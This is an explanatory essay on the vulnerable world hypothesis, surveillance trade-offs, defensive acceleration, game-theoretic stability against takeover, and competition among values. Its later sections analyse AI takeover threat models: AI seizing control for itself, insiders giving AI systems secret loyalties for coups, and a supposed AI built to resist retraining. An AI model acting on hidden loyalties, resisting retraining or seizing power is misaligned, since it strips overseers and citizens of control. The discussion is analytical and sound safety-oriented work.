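Bargains and penalties do not work on someone who wants to destroy civilisation and is willing to die in the attempt, because that person has nothing to lose. A few such people probably exist already, but killing on a vast scale takes resources that hardly anyone has. If technology made such killing easy, governments might be able to prevent it only by watching everybody.

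### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a beneficial technology, a grey one brings both benefits and harms, and a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

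The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

1. Weak preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. Weak global governance. No reliable mechanism solves worldwide coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
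3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

Bostrom's main illustration starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have worked it out. Governments could have closed physics departments, but spies, careless employees and foreign scientists would have spread the idea anyway. After a few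 cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario; in the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

An attack that does more damage can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

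He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and preventing each would restrict different people.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Who loses freedom if society prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people with unusual motives can easily cause mass destruction | Easily made nuclear weapons | Everyone, through surveillance and limits on research and materials |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using weapons that devastate civilisation | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | States, which must disarm and admit inspectors |
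| 2b | Many people gain from slightly harmful actions that add up to disaster | Much worse global warming | People and businesses that want to go on doing the harm |
| 0 | People set off a disaster that they neither intended nor foresaw | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" | Researchers, who must wait for more safety checks |

Preventing Type 1 catastrophes, which one person or a small group could cause, threatens personal freedom most. Greenhouse gases build up slowly, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. But a single release of a sufficiently deadly pathogen could be catastrophic, so governments would have to stop every attempt beforehand.

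### What the remedies would restrict

Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" to show what near-perfect policing might involve. He chose the name for its Orwellian sound. Everyone wears the tag, a device with cameras and microphones, around the neck. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the person or send a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors monitor them. If the system cost $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output.

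On Pettit's republican account, Bostrom's surveillance tag would reduce individual freedom even though it does not stop anyone from choosing a spouse or a religion, because the people who run the system could interfere with anyone at will. Bostrom also accepts that people who feel they are always being recorded may become guarded and conventional. Governments might also restrict people directly, by limiting what scientists study and publish or by locking up anyone who seemed more than 1% likely to attack a city.

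If a single release could kill billions, no country could opt out of surveillance. A state that refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy would endanger everyone else, and Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters terrorists. In the archipelago of self-governing communities, even people who hated surveillance would have to accept it.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

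If *n* people each have a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a million people with a one-in-a-million chance each, this is about 63%. To keep the yearly risk under 1%, each person's chance would have to be about one in a hundred million. Even a 1% yearly risk adds up to about 63% over a century.

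Society could get the same hundredfold reduction by cutting the number of people with the means from a million to ten thousand. Changing people's motives is less promising. Halving everyone's chance of causing a catastrophe would lower the yearly risk in this example only from 63% to 39%. Bostrom expects that halving the apocalyptic residual would usually reduce the risk much less, perhaps by 5–10%.

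His reason is that nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be. Devastating civilisation might take one attacker or a hundred thousand, a range of five tenfold steps. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of the five steps, the chance of this is about 6%, because a halving covers about 0.3 of a step.

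Rare attackers are also hard to identify. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. A monitoring system that flagged 99% of those 8,000 and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everyone else would give the police about 8 million innocent suspects, roughly a thousand for every plotter it caught, and would still miss 80 plotters. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Reaching even that ratio would require a system that wrongly flagged only one person in ten thousand.

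### Doubts about the danger and the cure

Bostrom mostly leaves others to discuss the drawbacks of such powers, because he considers them well known, and he gives no overall verdict. Hanson replied to an early version in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He objects that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of strong government should look equally hard for unfamiliar dangers. Both sides have extreme but unlikely scenarios, which may be very hard to weigh against each other.

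A government that can stop every plotter could also use its power to rule permanently, and governments have carried out many of history's worst massacres. A government that can prevent a disaster may also choose not to, as states that subsidise fossil fuels show. Whether the protection is worth having depends on the size of the original risk. Suppose surveillance cuts the yearly risk of devastation from 0.5% to 0.1% but adds a 0.5% yearly risk of permanent tyranny. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should reject the surveillance. If the original risk were 63%, the same person should accept even a much less effective system.

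Hanson also doubts that the risk is growing. He had seen no data series to support the claim, made by many people in the technology world, that small groups can do ever more damage. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors do and found none.

This is a good reply to people who claim there is a trend, but a black ball could arrive without one. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) includes the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but one spark and a little oxygen might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the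 example shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable without suspecting it.

Nielsen calls cheap, simple instructions for catastrophic damage "recipes for ruin", and thinks the underlying disagreement in arguments about these risks is over whether any exist. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he predicts that under present institutions someone will probably discover one, and that superintelligence will greatly speed up the discovery. He admits this is largely an intuition, which people with a background in physics or chemistry tend to find more natural than economists do.

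In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, uses historical examples to argue for caution about security measures. There were many Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed its mass surveillance. Barak argues that, in hindsight, the loss of liberty was still not worth it. He wants safeguards based on evidence about both the risks and the methods, and believes that pursuing perfect safety will fail and also take away people's freedom.

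The precedents are less useful for the worst cases. A country can learn from experience how much security it needs against spies, because it can survive a few that go undetected, but it could not learn this way about a pathogen whose first release killed billions. Barak's demand for evidence still matters, though, because governments can describe almost any threat as one that allows no mistakes.

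### Monitoring that reveals only violations

Privacy might survive if monitors learned only about dangerous acts. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before a surveillance system operates and each official sees only the information that a decision requires. Nielsen asks whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He thinks there is plenty of room for improvement, since governments have usually built surveillance systems to serve themselves, with little outside oversight.

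Cryptography can help because a zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For instance, a company that makes DNA to order might prove to an inspector that it had checked every order against a list of dangerous sequences. The inspector would learn about any matches but not what other customers had bought.

Monitoring works best when a dangerous activity has to pass through a few places. Bostrom suggests limiting DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored companies, so that people could not buy their own machines. But if a bomb could be made from glass and batteries, sensors would have to cover every home. Proofs about what the monitoring software did with its data would not reveal a bomb-maker beyond the sensors' range.

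Somebody also has to decide what belongs on the list of violations. A government could add political meetings, though this would be harder if independent bodies had to approve every change. The list would also include only dangers that someone has already thought of. To catch unfamiliar ones, the system would have to flag anything unusual, and each false alarm would expose an innocent person's private life to an official.

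Good design can therefore protect people with much less loss of privacy, but they still lose the freedom to do what is forbidden. That loss matters to a scientist whose research could lead to either a vaccine or a weapon.

### Defensive acceleration

Another approach is to let people keep their freedom and make attacks fail. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without handing more power to a central authority.

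Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has already stopped two earlier outbreaks, most buildings filter their air, and people carry devices that detect the virus. About 60% of them wear a mask when the device beeps and stay home if they test positive, and the disease disappears within two months. Suppose each infected person would pass the virus to three others, and air filtering reduces this to two. If 60% of people then take precautions that completely stop them from passing it on, each infected person infects an average of 0.8 others and the outbreak shrinks. This defence works even if the other 40% ignore the advice, whereas preventive policing fails if it misses one determined attacker.

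In the rare-attacker calculation, a defence that stopped 99 out of 100 attacks would reduce the yearly risk from 63% to about 1% without changing anyone's motives or monitoring anyone. Two layers that each stopped 90% of attacks would have the same effect if they failed independently.

Faster progress in general could also help by shortening the time between a dangerous invention and its antidote. Suppose the invention arrives ten years before the antidote and creates a 5% risk of catastrophe in each of those years. The total risk is about 40%. If the gap shrinks to five years, the total falls to about 23%, as long as faster progress does not also make the invention easier to use. None of this helps if there is no antidote. Nielsen describes "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against whatever else people invented. A cheap way to create a large black hole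 on Earth would be one. He thinks that is implausible, but he is more worried about self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. The only protection against a dominant recipe may be to suppress the research that leads to it.

Defensive acceleration therefore removes the conflict only if the offence-defence balance can be made to favour defence. Buterin largely accepts this. He writes that liberal and democratic structures do best when defence is easy, and that when defence is hard, the likely result is a war of all against all followed by rule by the strongest.

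People also have to build the defences, but markets supply too few because many defences benefit everyone, whether or not they pay. Nielsen points out that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved this problem, and suggests taxing dangerous technologies. Another critic, in *reply to vitalik on d acc*, doubts that inventors would keep to Buterin's criteria for generations.

Critics told Buterin that superintelligence could arrive within about six years, too soon for slow defensive work. He replied that he would first make people legally liable for damage their AI causes. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. One design would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that let the hardware run only if three international bodies approved every week. This is central control, but it restricts data centres and not laptops,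 so ordinary people would lose much less freedom than under Bostrom's tags.

### Evidence from 2026

AI has made cyberattacks cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking tools designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. It relied on incidents that organisations reported, which are enough to detect a rise but not to measure how much of it AI caused.

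Defenders have the same technology. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, and that by early November experts had not seen exploitation rise in step with discoveries. Exploitation could still rise even if attackers keep using only a small share of the flaws found. For example, if they exploited a steady 1.4% and the yearly total doubled from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws would rise from 700 to 1,400.

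The evidence so far does not show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they install the fix before someone attacks, and many organisations are slow to do so. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks more than attackers' aims. Most attackers today want money or secrets, so the number of attacks is weak evidence of how many people would try to destroy civilisation if they could.

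The best evidence on biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Leading models had previously beaten experts on written tests about laboratory work, but earlier hands-on studies were rare and usually small or short.

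The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent biologists, but much weaker evidence that they had no effect. If the two groups were the same size, a doubling of the success rate from 10% to 20% would probably not have reached statistical significance. Even rare successes matter when the risk is a catastrophe. If AI raised the share of people who could make a weapon from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, the number of potential attackers would double, but a trial would need tens of thousands of people to detect this.

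The trial also cannot show what later models can do. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and a stronger one might guide a beginner through the steps where participants failed, or operate laboratory equipment itself. The trial did not test trained biologists either, and they may gain more from the same advice.

So far, the evidence supports narrow controls better than universal monitoring. Bostrom himself suggests starting with background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials and stricter rules for suppliers. These measures restrict relatively few people and give time to build defences. He argues for going further because a system like the freedom tag would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. Waiting is therefore risky, but a system built in advance would be open to abuse from its first day,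 even if the discovery never came. The case for building one in advance would be stronger if researchers had good reason to expect a cheap weapon that no defence could stop.

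## Distributed power and stability against takeover

A government that could stop every would-be mass killer could also make itself permanent. That would be a takeover, in which a person, a group or an AI seizes lasting control over everyone else. Takeover differs from misuse by individuals who only want to destroy, and from a slow loss of human influence that nobody intends. It could happen in three main ways:

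- An AI takes control for itself, in pursuit of goals that its developers did not mean to give it.
- A small group, such as a president's inner circle or a company's executives, uses obedient AI to seize a country and perhaps later the world.
- A state with much better AI than its rivals conquers them or forces them to submit.

Precautions against one kind of takeover can make another easier. If a single closely guarded project builds all the most powerful AI, fewer developers can lose control of a system, but no one else has power comparable to that of the people who run the project. Dozens of companies and countries building it can restrain each other, but any of them might make a disastrous mistake.

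### Three parties and a prize

Whether a multipolar world can last depends partly on how coalitions behave. Suppose Ada, Ben and Chloe have 100 units of wealth between them, and any two can impose a new division on the third. As in their votes on the star systems, no division is stable, because at least one of them always has something that the other two can take and share.

People who look ahead may still keep a division they could overturn. Suppose Ada and Ben have 50 each and Chloe has nothing. Chloe offers Ada 60, which would leave 40 for Chloe and nothing for Ben. If Ada accepts, Ben can offer Chloe an even split, and Ada will lose everything, so she does better to refuse Chloe's offer.

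Game theorists describe this kind of stability with a stable set, here a set of possible divisions of wealth. No coalition can gain by forcing a move from one division in the set to another, but from every division outside the set, some coalition can gain by forcing a move into it. *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) discusses a three-party game in which the larger coalition wins, or the richer one if they are equal in size. The game's only stable set consists of the three divisions in which two parties split everything evenly and the third gets nothing.

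### When resources give power

Winning a prize in that game gives Ada no extra votes, but winning territory, factories or computing power would help her in the next war. Suppose a party's strength equals its resources, and any side with more than half of the total can take everything. If Ada has 40 units, Ben 35 and Chloe 25, Ada and Ben could destroy Chloe and share her 25 units.

| Ada's share of Chloe's 25 | Ada then has | Ben then has | Result |
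|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 55 | Ben can take everything |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | Neither can beat the other |
| 15 | 55 | 45 | Ada can take everything |

Ada and Ben can divide what they capture from Chloe in only one way that is safe for both. If they misjudge the value of a captured data centre by a single unit, one of them will be able to overpower the other. Both therefore have a reason to protect Chloe, even if neither cares about her. Chloe could also protect herself by giving Ada 10 units, which would leave Ada with 50, Ben with 35 and Chloe with 15. Ben should then refuse to help Ada attack Chloe, because if Ada gained anything at all, he would be her next target.

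The economist James Jordan (2001) worked out which divisions of wealth form the stable set when wealth is the only source of power and any coalition with more than half can take everything. They are the divisions in which one player has exactly half, and those that split everything equally among one, two, four, eight or any other power of two. Three equal players are not in the set, because two of them could rob the third, and neither could then rob the other. Four equal players are in the set, because if three of them robbed the fourth, each would have a third, and two of those three could then rob the remaining one.

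In *Pillage and Property* (2006), Jordan assumes that any coalition can rob any weaker one, at no cost and with certainty, while everyone else stays out of it. Ben, with 35, could then rob Chloe, with 15, and Ada would not intervene. Rowat and Kerber report that when power equals wealth, three parties have only three kinds of stable division: everything to one, half each to two, or a half, a quarter and a quarter. Only the last leaves all three with any wealth. Jordan also proved that every stable set contains only finitely many divisions, although there are infinitely many ways to divide wealth. A good harvest or a new invention could therefore turn a stable division into an unstable one.

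*Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, states try to maximise their resources, resources decide wars, and no outside body enforces agreements. The paper shows that in at least one such world, "albeit an abstract one", every state stays independent. Related work by Niou and Ordeshook shows that, under their assumptions about coalitions, every state is safe if and only if every state is essential, meaning that some coalition would win with its help and lose without it.

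If three states hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of total power, each is essential to some majority, because any two together have more than half. If four states hold 40, 30, 25 and 5 percent, nobody needs the smallest state's help to win. The large states may be secure in such a world while they divide up the small ones.

How unequal a balance can be depends on how wealth turns into power. If power grows with the square root of wealth, Rowat and Kerber find a stable division in which the largest party holds two-thirds of the wealth and the other two hold a sixth each. AI might instead make power grow faster than wealth. If power grew with the square of wealth, two equal allies could match the largest party only if it held no more than about 41% of the wealth.

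Strength may also come from something other than wealth. Suppose Ada has 50 units to Ben's and Chloe's 25 each, and better AI adds the equivalent of another 10 to her strength. She can now beat both of them together, by 60 to 50. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) studies parties that differ in this way and finds that with three of them, there is often no stable set. This means that the theory cannot identify a lasting balance, not that war is certain. These models are also too pessimistic because they assume that robbery is free and always succeeds, while real wars are expensive and risky.

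### The commitment problem

Because war destroys things, two countries can always divide what they have in a way that both would prefer to fighting. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon described several reasons why they may fight anyway. One is the commitment problem, in which a country cannot credibly promise to keep a deal after it becomes stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately, including preventive wars and attacks by countries that gain from striking first.

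Suppose two countries are competing for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner gets the prize in every period that remains, and each pays a cost of *c*. The declining country would win with probability *q*₁ if it fought now and *q*₂ if it fought later. Fighting now is worth 2*q*₁ − *c* to it. If it waits, the most its rival can offer now is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, the rival has no reason to offer more than the declining country could get by fighting then, which is *q*₂ − *c*. The declining country therefore attacks now if

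2*q*₁ − *c* > 1 + (*q*₂ − *c*).

Suppose the declining country's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.2, and the cost of war is 0.1 for each country. Attacking is worth 1.3 and waiting is worth at most 1.1, so it attacks. Both countries would do better than this if they split the prize 70 to 30 in both periods. The declining country would get 1.4 instead of 1.3, and its rival would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But both know that in the second period the rival could offer only 0.1 without provoking an attack.

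The cost of war is on both sides of the inequality, so a small increase in it doesn't affect whether the countries fight. Cost begins to matter once it exceeds *q*₂, because the declining country would then rather accept nothing in the second period than fight. In the example, a cost above 0.4 prevents war. Nuclear weapons can make war costly enough that countries would rather accept decline, but AI that could disable an enemy's nuclear weapons would remove this protection.

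If the declining country's chance of winning is now 70%, it attacks only if that chance will fall below 40%. AI could make such falls much faster. Suppose the country's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined output, which begins at 70%. If its own output stays constant, its rival's output has to double just over three times to reduce that share to 20%. At the past century's pace of growth in output per person, this would take more than a hundred years. At the rates Hanson considered possible after human-level machine intelligence, it would take about three years or about three months, depending on the rate.

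A longer-lasting prize also makes war more tempting. If the winner kept the prize for eleven periods instead of two, and the balance of power stopped changing after the second, a fall of just over 0.03 would be enough to cause an attack. AI could also make war more tempting if it let the winner rule indefinitely.

Powell describes another way a war can start. A country that deters its enemy has to pay for armed forces year after year, and it may decide that a war to remove the threat would cost less. An expensive AI arms race would give countries more reason to choose war.

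### Limiting the growth of power

The declining country has nothing to fear if its rival agrees to stay weak enough. Chadefaux (2011) points out in *Bargaining over power* that states often create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes for this reason. In the example, the rival could stop growing when the declining country's chance of winning reached 0.4. The declining country would then get 1 now and 0.3 later, as much as it expects from war, and the rival would get 0.7 instead of 0.5. In Chadefaux's model, shifts in power cause war only if something prevents states from bargaining over power itself.

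A country can give up missiles without giving up medicine, but the same AI data centre can be used to design both drugs and weapons. Limiting a rival's computing power might therefore also make the rival less prosperous, and it would not prevent a better algorithm from shifting the balance of power.

Each side also has to be able to see that the other is keeping to the limits. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes research by Debs and Monteiro on how uncertainty can cause a preventive war even when the other side is not arming. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US government wrongly believed that Iraq had a nuclear programme. Inspectors who could reliably tell what a data centre was doing might prevent a similar mistake about AI.

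They could not prevent every war, because accurate information sometimes makes a state more willing to fight. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became readier to fight as it grew more confident that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy Hitler.

### Coups with AI

A balance between states does not protect citizens from their own leaders. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a state has needed soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse. Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

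1. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. A head of state might, for example, command military robots that obey orders even when the orders are illegal.
2. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. Governments and armies might then use those systems without knowing whom they really serve, and the systems could pass the loyalty on to the successors they help build.
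3. A few people could keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or developing weapons.

Suppose a coup needs a thousand soldiers, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does is about 0.004%. A thousand copies of one AI model don't provide this protection, because they will probably all obey or all refuse. If developers train the model well, a coup becomes harder than it has ever been, but one successful attempt to tamper with the model could give the plotters control of the whole army.

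Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments forbid AI systems from helping with coups, protect the systems against tampering, have outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the most powerful capabilities. These measures would need to be in place early, because a leader who already commands a loyal AI army has no reason to let anyone inspect it.

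A human-led coup could also lead to an AI takeover. In a LessWrong comment on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it. A misaligned system would then have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself.

### The guardian argument

One response to all these dangers is to create a guardian, a body powerful enough to stop anyone from taking over. The objection to it has five steps:

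1. A takeover might come from anyone, including the strongest state or a coalition of states.
2. To be sure of stopping every takeover, the guardian must be able to defeat everyone else combined.
3. Anyone who can defeat everyone else combined can also take control of them.
4. The guardian could therefore take over.
5. Stability against takeover requires that nobody can.

If the premises are true, no guardian can be perfect, however well it behaves. People can accept a world government that they are able to dismiss, but if it could defeat all of them together, they could dismiss it only with its consent.

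The second premise is too strong, however. A guardian does not need to be stronger than everyone else, because the victims will fight on its side. Suppose Ada, Ben and Chloe have 40, 35 and 25 units of power, and they create a guardian with 50. If Ada and Ben attack Chloe, the guardian can join her and make the sides equal at 75. It can protect any other victim in the same way. But on its own it cannot beat even the two weakest parties, Ben and Chloe, who have 60 units together.

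The guardian could still join a takeover. With Ada's help, it would have 90 units against 60. If the larger side always wins, no distribution of power can rule out a winning coalition, so safety depends on making such a coalition unlikely or making attack harder. If an attacker needed more than three times the defender's strength, even Ada and Ben together could not conquer Chloe, and the three would not need a guardian.

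The third premise is also doubtful, because a body may be able to stop people without being able to command them. Under Buterin's proposal, AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies, which could approve either all the chips or none. The bodies could shut down the world's industrial AI, but they couldn't keep their own running while everyone else's stopped. They could still threaten a shutdown to get their way, though a shutdown would hurt them too.

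### Dividing the guardian's power

Dividing control of a guardian among three separate bodies makes it harder for any one of them to misuse the guardian. Suppose each body independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. The guardian's safety then depends on how many of them must agree before it uses force.

| Bodies that must agree | Chance that corrupt bodies can order a takeover | Chance that corrupt bodies can block a rescue |
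|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Mutual vetoes protect very well against abuse, but they make the guardian much less reliable when someone else attempts a takeover. Adding more bodies can improve both protection and reliability without removing the trade-off. However, the calculation assumes that the bodies fail independently. If all three rely on advice from the same AI model, and that model has a 10% chance of having a secret loyalty, it could corrupt all of them at once. The risk of abuse would then be at least 10% under any of the rules. The bodies therefore need different AI systems, preferably from different developers, as well as different officials.

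Inspections could show citizens whether the guardian was preparing to seize power, but the warning would be useful only if citizens were still strong enough to resist. They would have to insist on inspections, and agree on how to respond to any violation, before the guardian gained its advantage.

The guardian's AI might also refuse illegitimate orders. This would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers used to give, and it could work even if every official were corrupt. It would be less useful against a foreign state whose own AI had not been trained to refuse such orders. The AI would also have to recognise an illegitimate order, which is difficult when two people both claim to have won an election. The models that Libert and colleagues tested on moral dilemmas sometimes behaved completely differently when the wording changed, and a plotter would look for wording that made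 the AI comply.

Whoever retrains the AI could also remove its scruples. Developers could make it resist retraining, but then any mistake in its idea of legitimacy might be permanent, and nobody could stop the AI itself. It would be safer to publish the rules the AI must follow and require several independent bodies to approve any change to them. This brings back the problem of vetoes, but delay matters less here because officials can take months to change the rules, whereas they may have only hours to stop a coup.

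### One power or many

Some people conclude that a singleton would be safer than any balance of power. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. With no rivals growing stronger, it would have no reason for preventive war and could slow AI development without fear of losing a race. It might also govern well, and a constitution could in principle leave most decisions to local communities.

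A multipolar world has to avoid takeover every year. Suppose creating a singleton carries a 30% chance of permanent tyranny, and a multipolar world has a 1% chance of takeover each year. The multipolar world is safer for the first 35 years, but after that its accumulated risk is higher. But if better defences and institutions halve the yearly risk every decade, the total never rises above about 18%. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether the yearly risk will fall, and nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers.

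The website The Intelligence Curse argues against centralising AI in a national or global project, because whoever ran it would control both technological progress and the means of production, and would have little reason to give them up. Marxist-Leninists promised that the dictatorship of the proletariat would be temporary, but centralisation gave Stalin the power to rule by terror. Even PauseAI, which proposes a global authority over the training of AI models, concedes that centralisation might make takeover more likely.

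The Soviet example is good evidence against trusting promises to give up power. It is weaker evidence against a singleton with several independent parts, because the Communist Party did not allow other institutions to check its power.

The Intelligence Curse instead proposes spreading AI widely, which would help other people keep their economic and political influence. It acknowledges that this also gives dangerous people more power, and that one catastrophe could lead frightened voters to support centralisation. It therefore recommends that governments fund defences such as DNA screening and more secure software before a disaster happens.

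Buterin supports spreading power for similar reasons. In a 2023 essay, he described nine polls of his Twitter followers. In each one, they preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly by a single group, such as a company, a government or an international body. The followers of a cryptocurrency founder are probably more suspicious of central authority than most people, but the results show that some people would give up a lot of progress to avoid a monopoly.

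Giving everyone a copy of an AI model does not give them equal power, because someone with a thousand times as much computing power can run a thousand times as many copies. Sharing the model also does not help if the next model can defeat all copies of it. Spreading AI protects people best when progress is gradual enough that no developer's lead is decisive, or when defence is easy enough that a lead matters less.

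If neither is true, a balance of power may not last long enough for people to improve it. If at least one is true, people have a good reason to begin with many powers, because they could still agree to create a central authority later, whereas if they began with a singleton, it might never let them reverse that choice.

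## Free competition and the survival of costly values

A world of many powers could avoid conquest and still lose most of its variety. Leisure, art and care for the weak all use resources that could have gone to growth. If everyone is free to compete, groups that spend resources on them may gradually fall behind groups that don't.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this worry in a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?* He expects machines to outcompete human workers eventually, but human values could still direct a world in which AI does all the work. Similarly, when parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it and the children benefit. Carlsmith asks whether human values would survive competition even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

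### Races that everyone would like to stop

Some competition leaves all the competitors worse off. Suppose Ben and Chloe are settling a region of 1,000 star systems. If both travel at a moderate speed, each gets 500. If both go as fast as they can, each still reaches 500 but burns 100 of them as fuel, leaving 400. If only Ben hurries, he ends up with 600 and Chloe with 300. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both hurry.

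An agreement solves this problem if each side can check that the other is keeping it. Carlsmith is optimistic about many such cases, including arms races, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises more credible.

Now suppose Chloe wants to expand as fast as possible for its own sake and doesn't care how many systems are left to live in. Ben can't persuade her to slow down. Carlsmith calls values like hers "locust-like", though he came to regret the name because it makes the people who hold them sound like pests. Agreement solves the first race but not this one, though people often treat the two as the same problem.

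### What a small difference in saving does

Growth-only values can win without violence. Suppose the Gardeners own 99% of all resources and the Expanders own 1%. Resources can grow by 3% a year, the average Bostrom (2009) gives for the world economy over three decades. The Gardeners spend a tenth of their growth on music, parks and care for the sick, so their holdings grow by 2.7% a year, while the Expanders reinvest everything and grow by the full 3%.

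If growth is continuous, the Gardeners own 99 × e^(−0.003*t*) times as much as the Expanders after *t* years. The two groups own equal amounts after ln 99 / 0.003 ≈ 1,530 years.

| Year | Gardeners' share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 500 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 1,530 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 20% |
| 3,000 | 1% |

The Gardeners get richer throughout, so if they only want good lives for themselves, they have lost nothing by year 1,530. But they have lost a great deal if they wanted gardens across most of the universe, or if the Expanders can use their growing share to take the rest.

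Faster growth speeds this up, because the Gardeners fall to half after the Expanders' holdings double about 66 times, however long each doubling takes. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, suggests that within this century the economy might start doubling every two weeks. At that pace, 66 doublings would take about two and a half years.

But there may not be enough resources for 66 doublings. By the time the groups are equal, their combined holdings will have grown by a factor of almost two billion billion. The Sun gives out roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. If resources grew in step with energy use and stopped at the Sun's total output, growth would end after a little over 1,100 years, with the Gardeners still holding about 77%.

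From then on, the Expanders could gain only by taking what the Gardeners own. Suppose they spend their whole income of 23 on weapons. If each unit of defence stops ten units of attack, the Gardeners need to spend only 2.3 of their 77 to be safe. Since there is nothing left to grow into, they can spend the rest on what they value without losing any of their share. If stopping each unit of attack took four units of defence, they would need 92, more than they have. The erosion therefore stops once people have claimed all the resources and can defend them.

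### Copying the winner's strategy

The Gardeners could also save everything until growth ends and plant their gardens afterwards. This is the idea behind Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is roughly that people with similar resources can copy whatever an AI with bad values does to gain influence, then use that influence for their own ends. If people and the AIs on their side begin with 99% of resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence.

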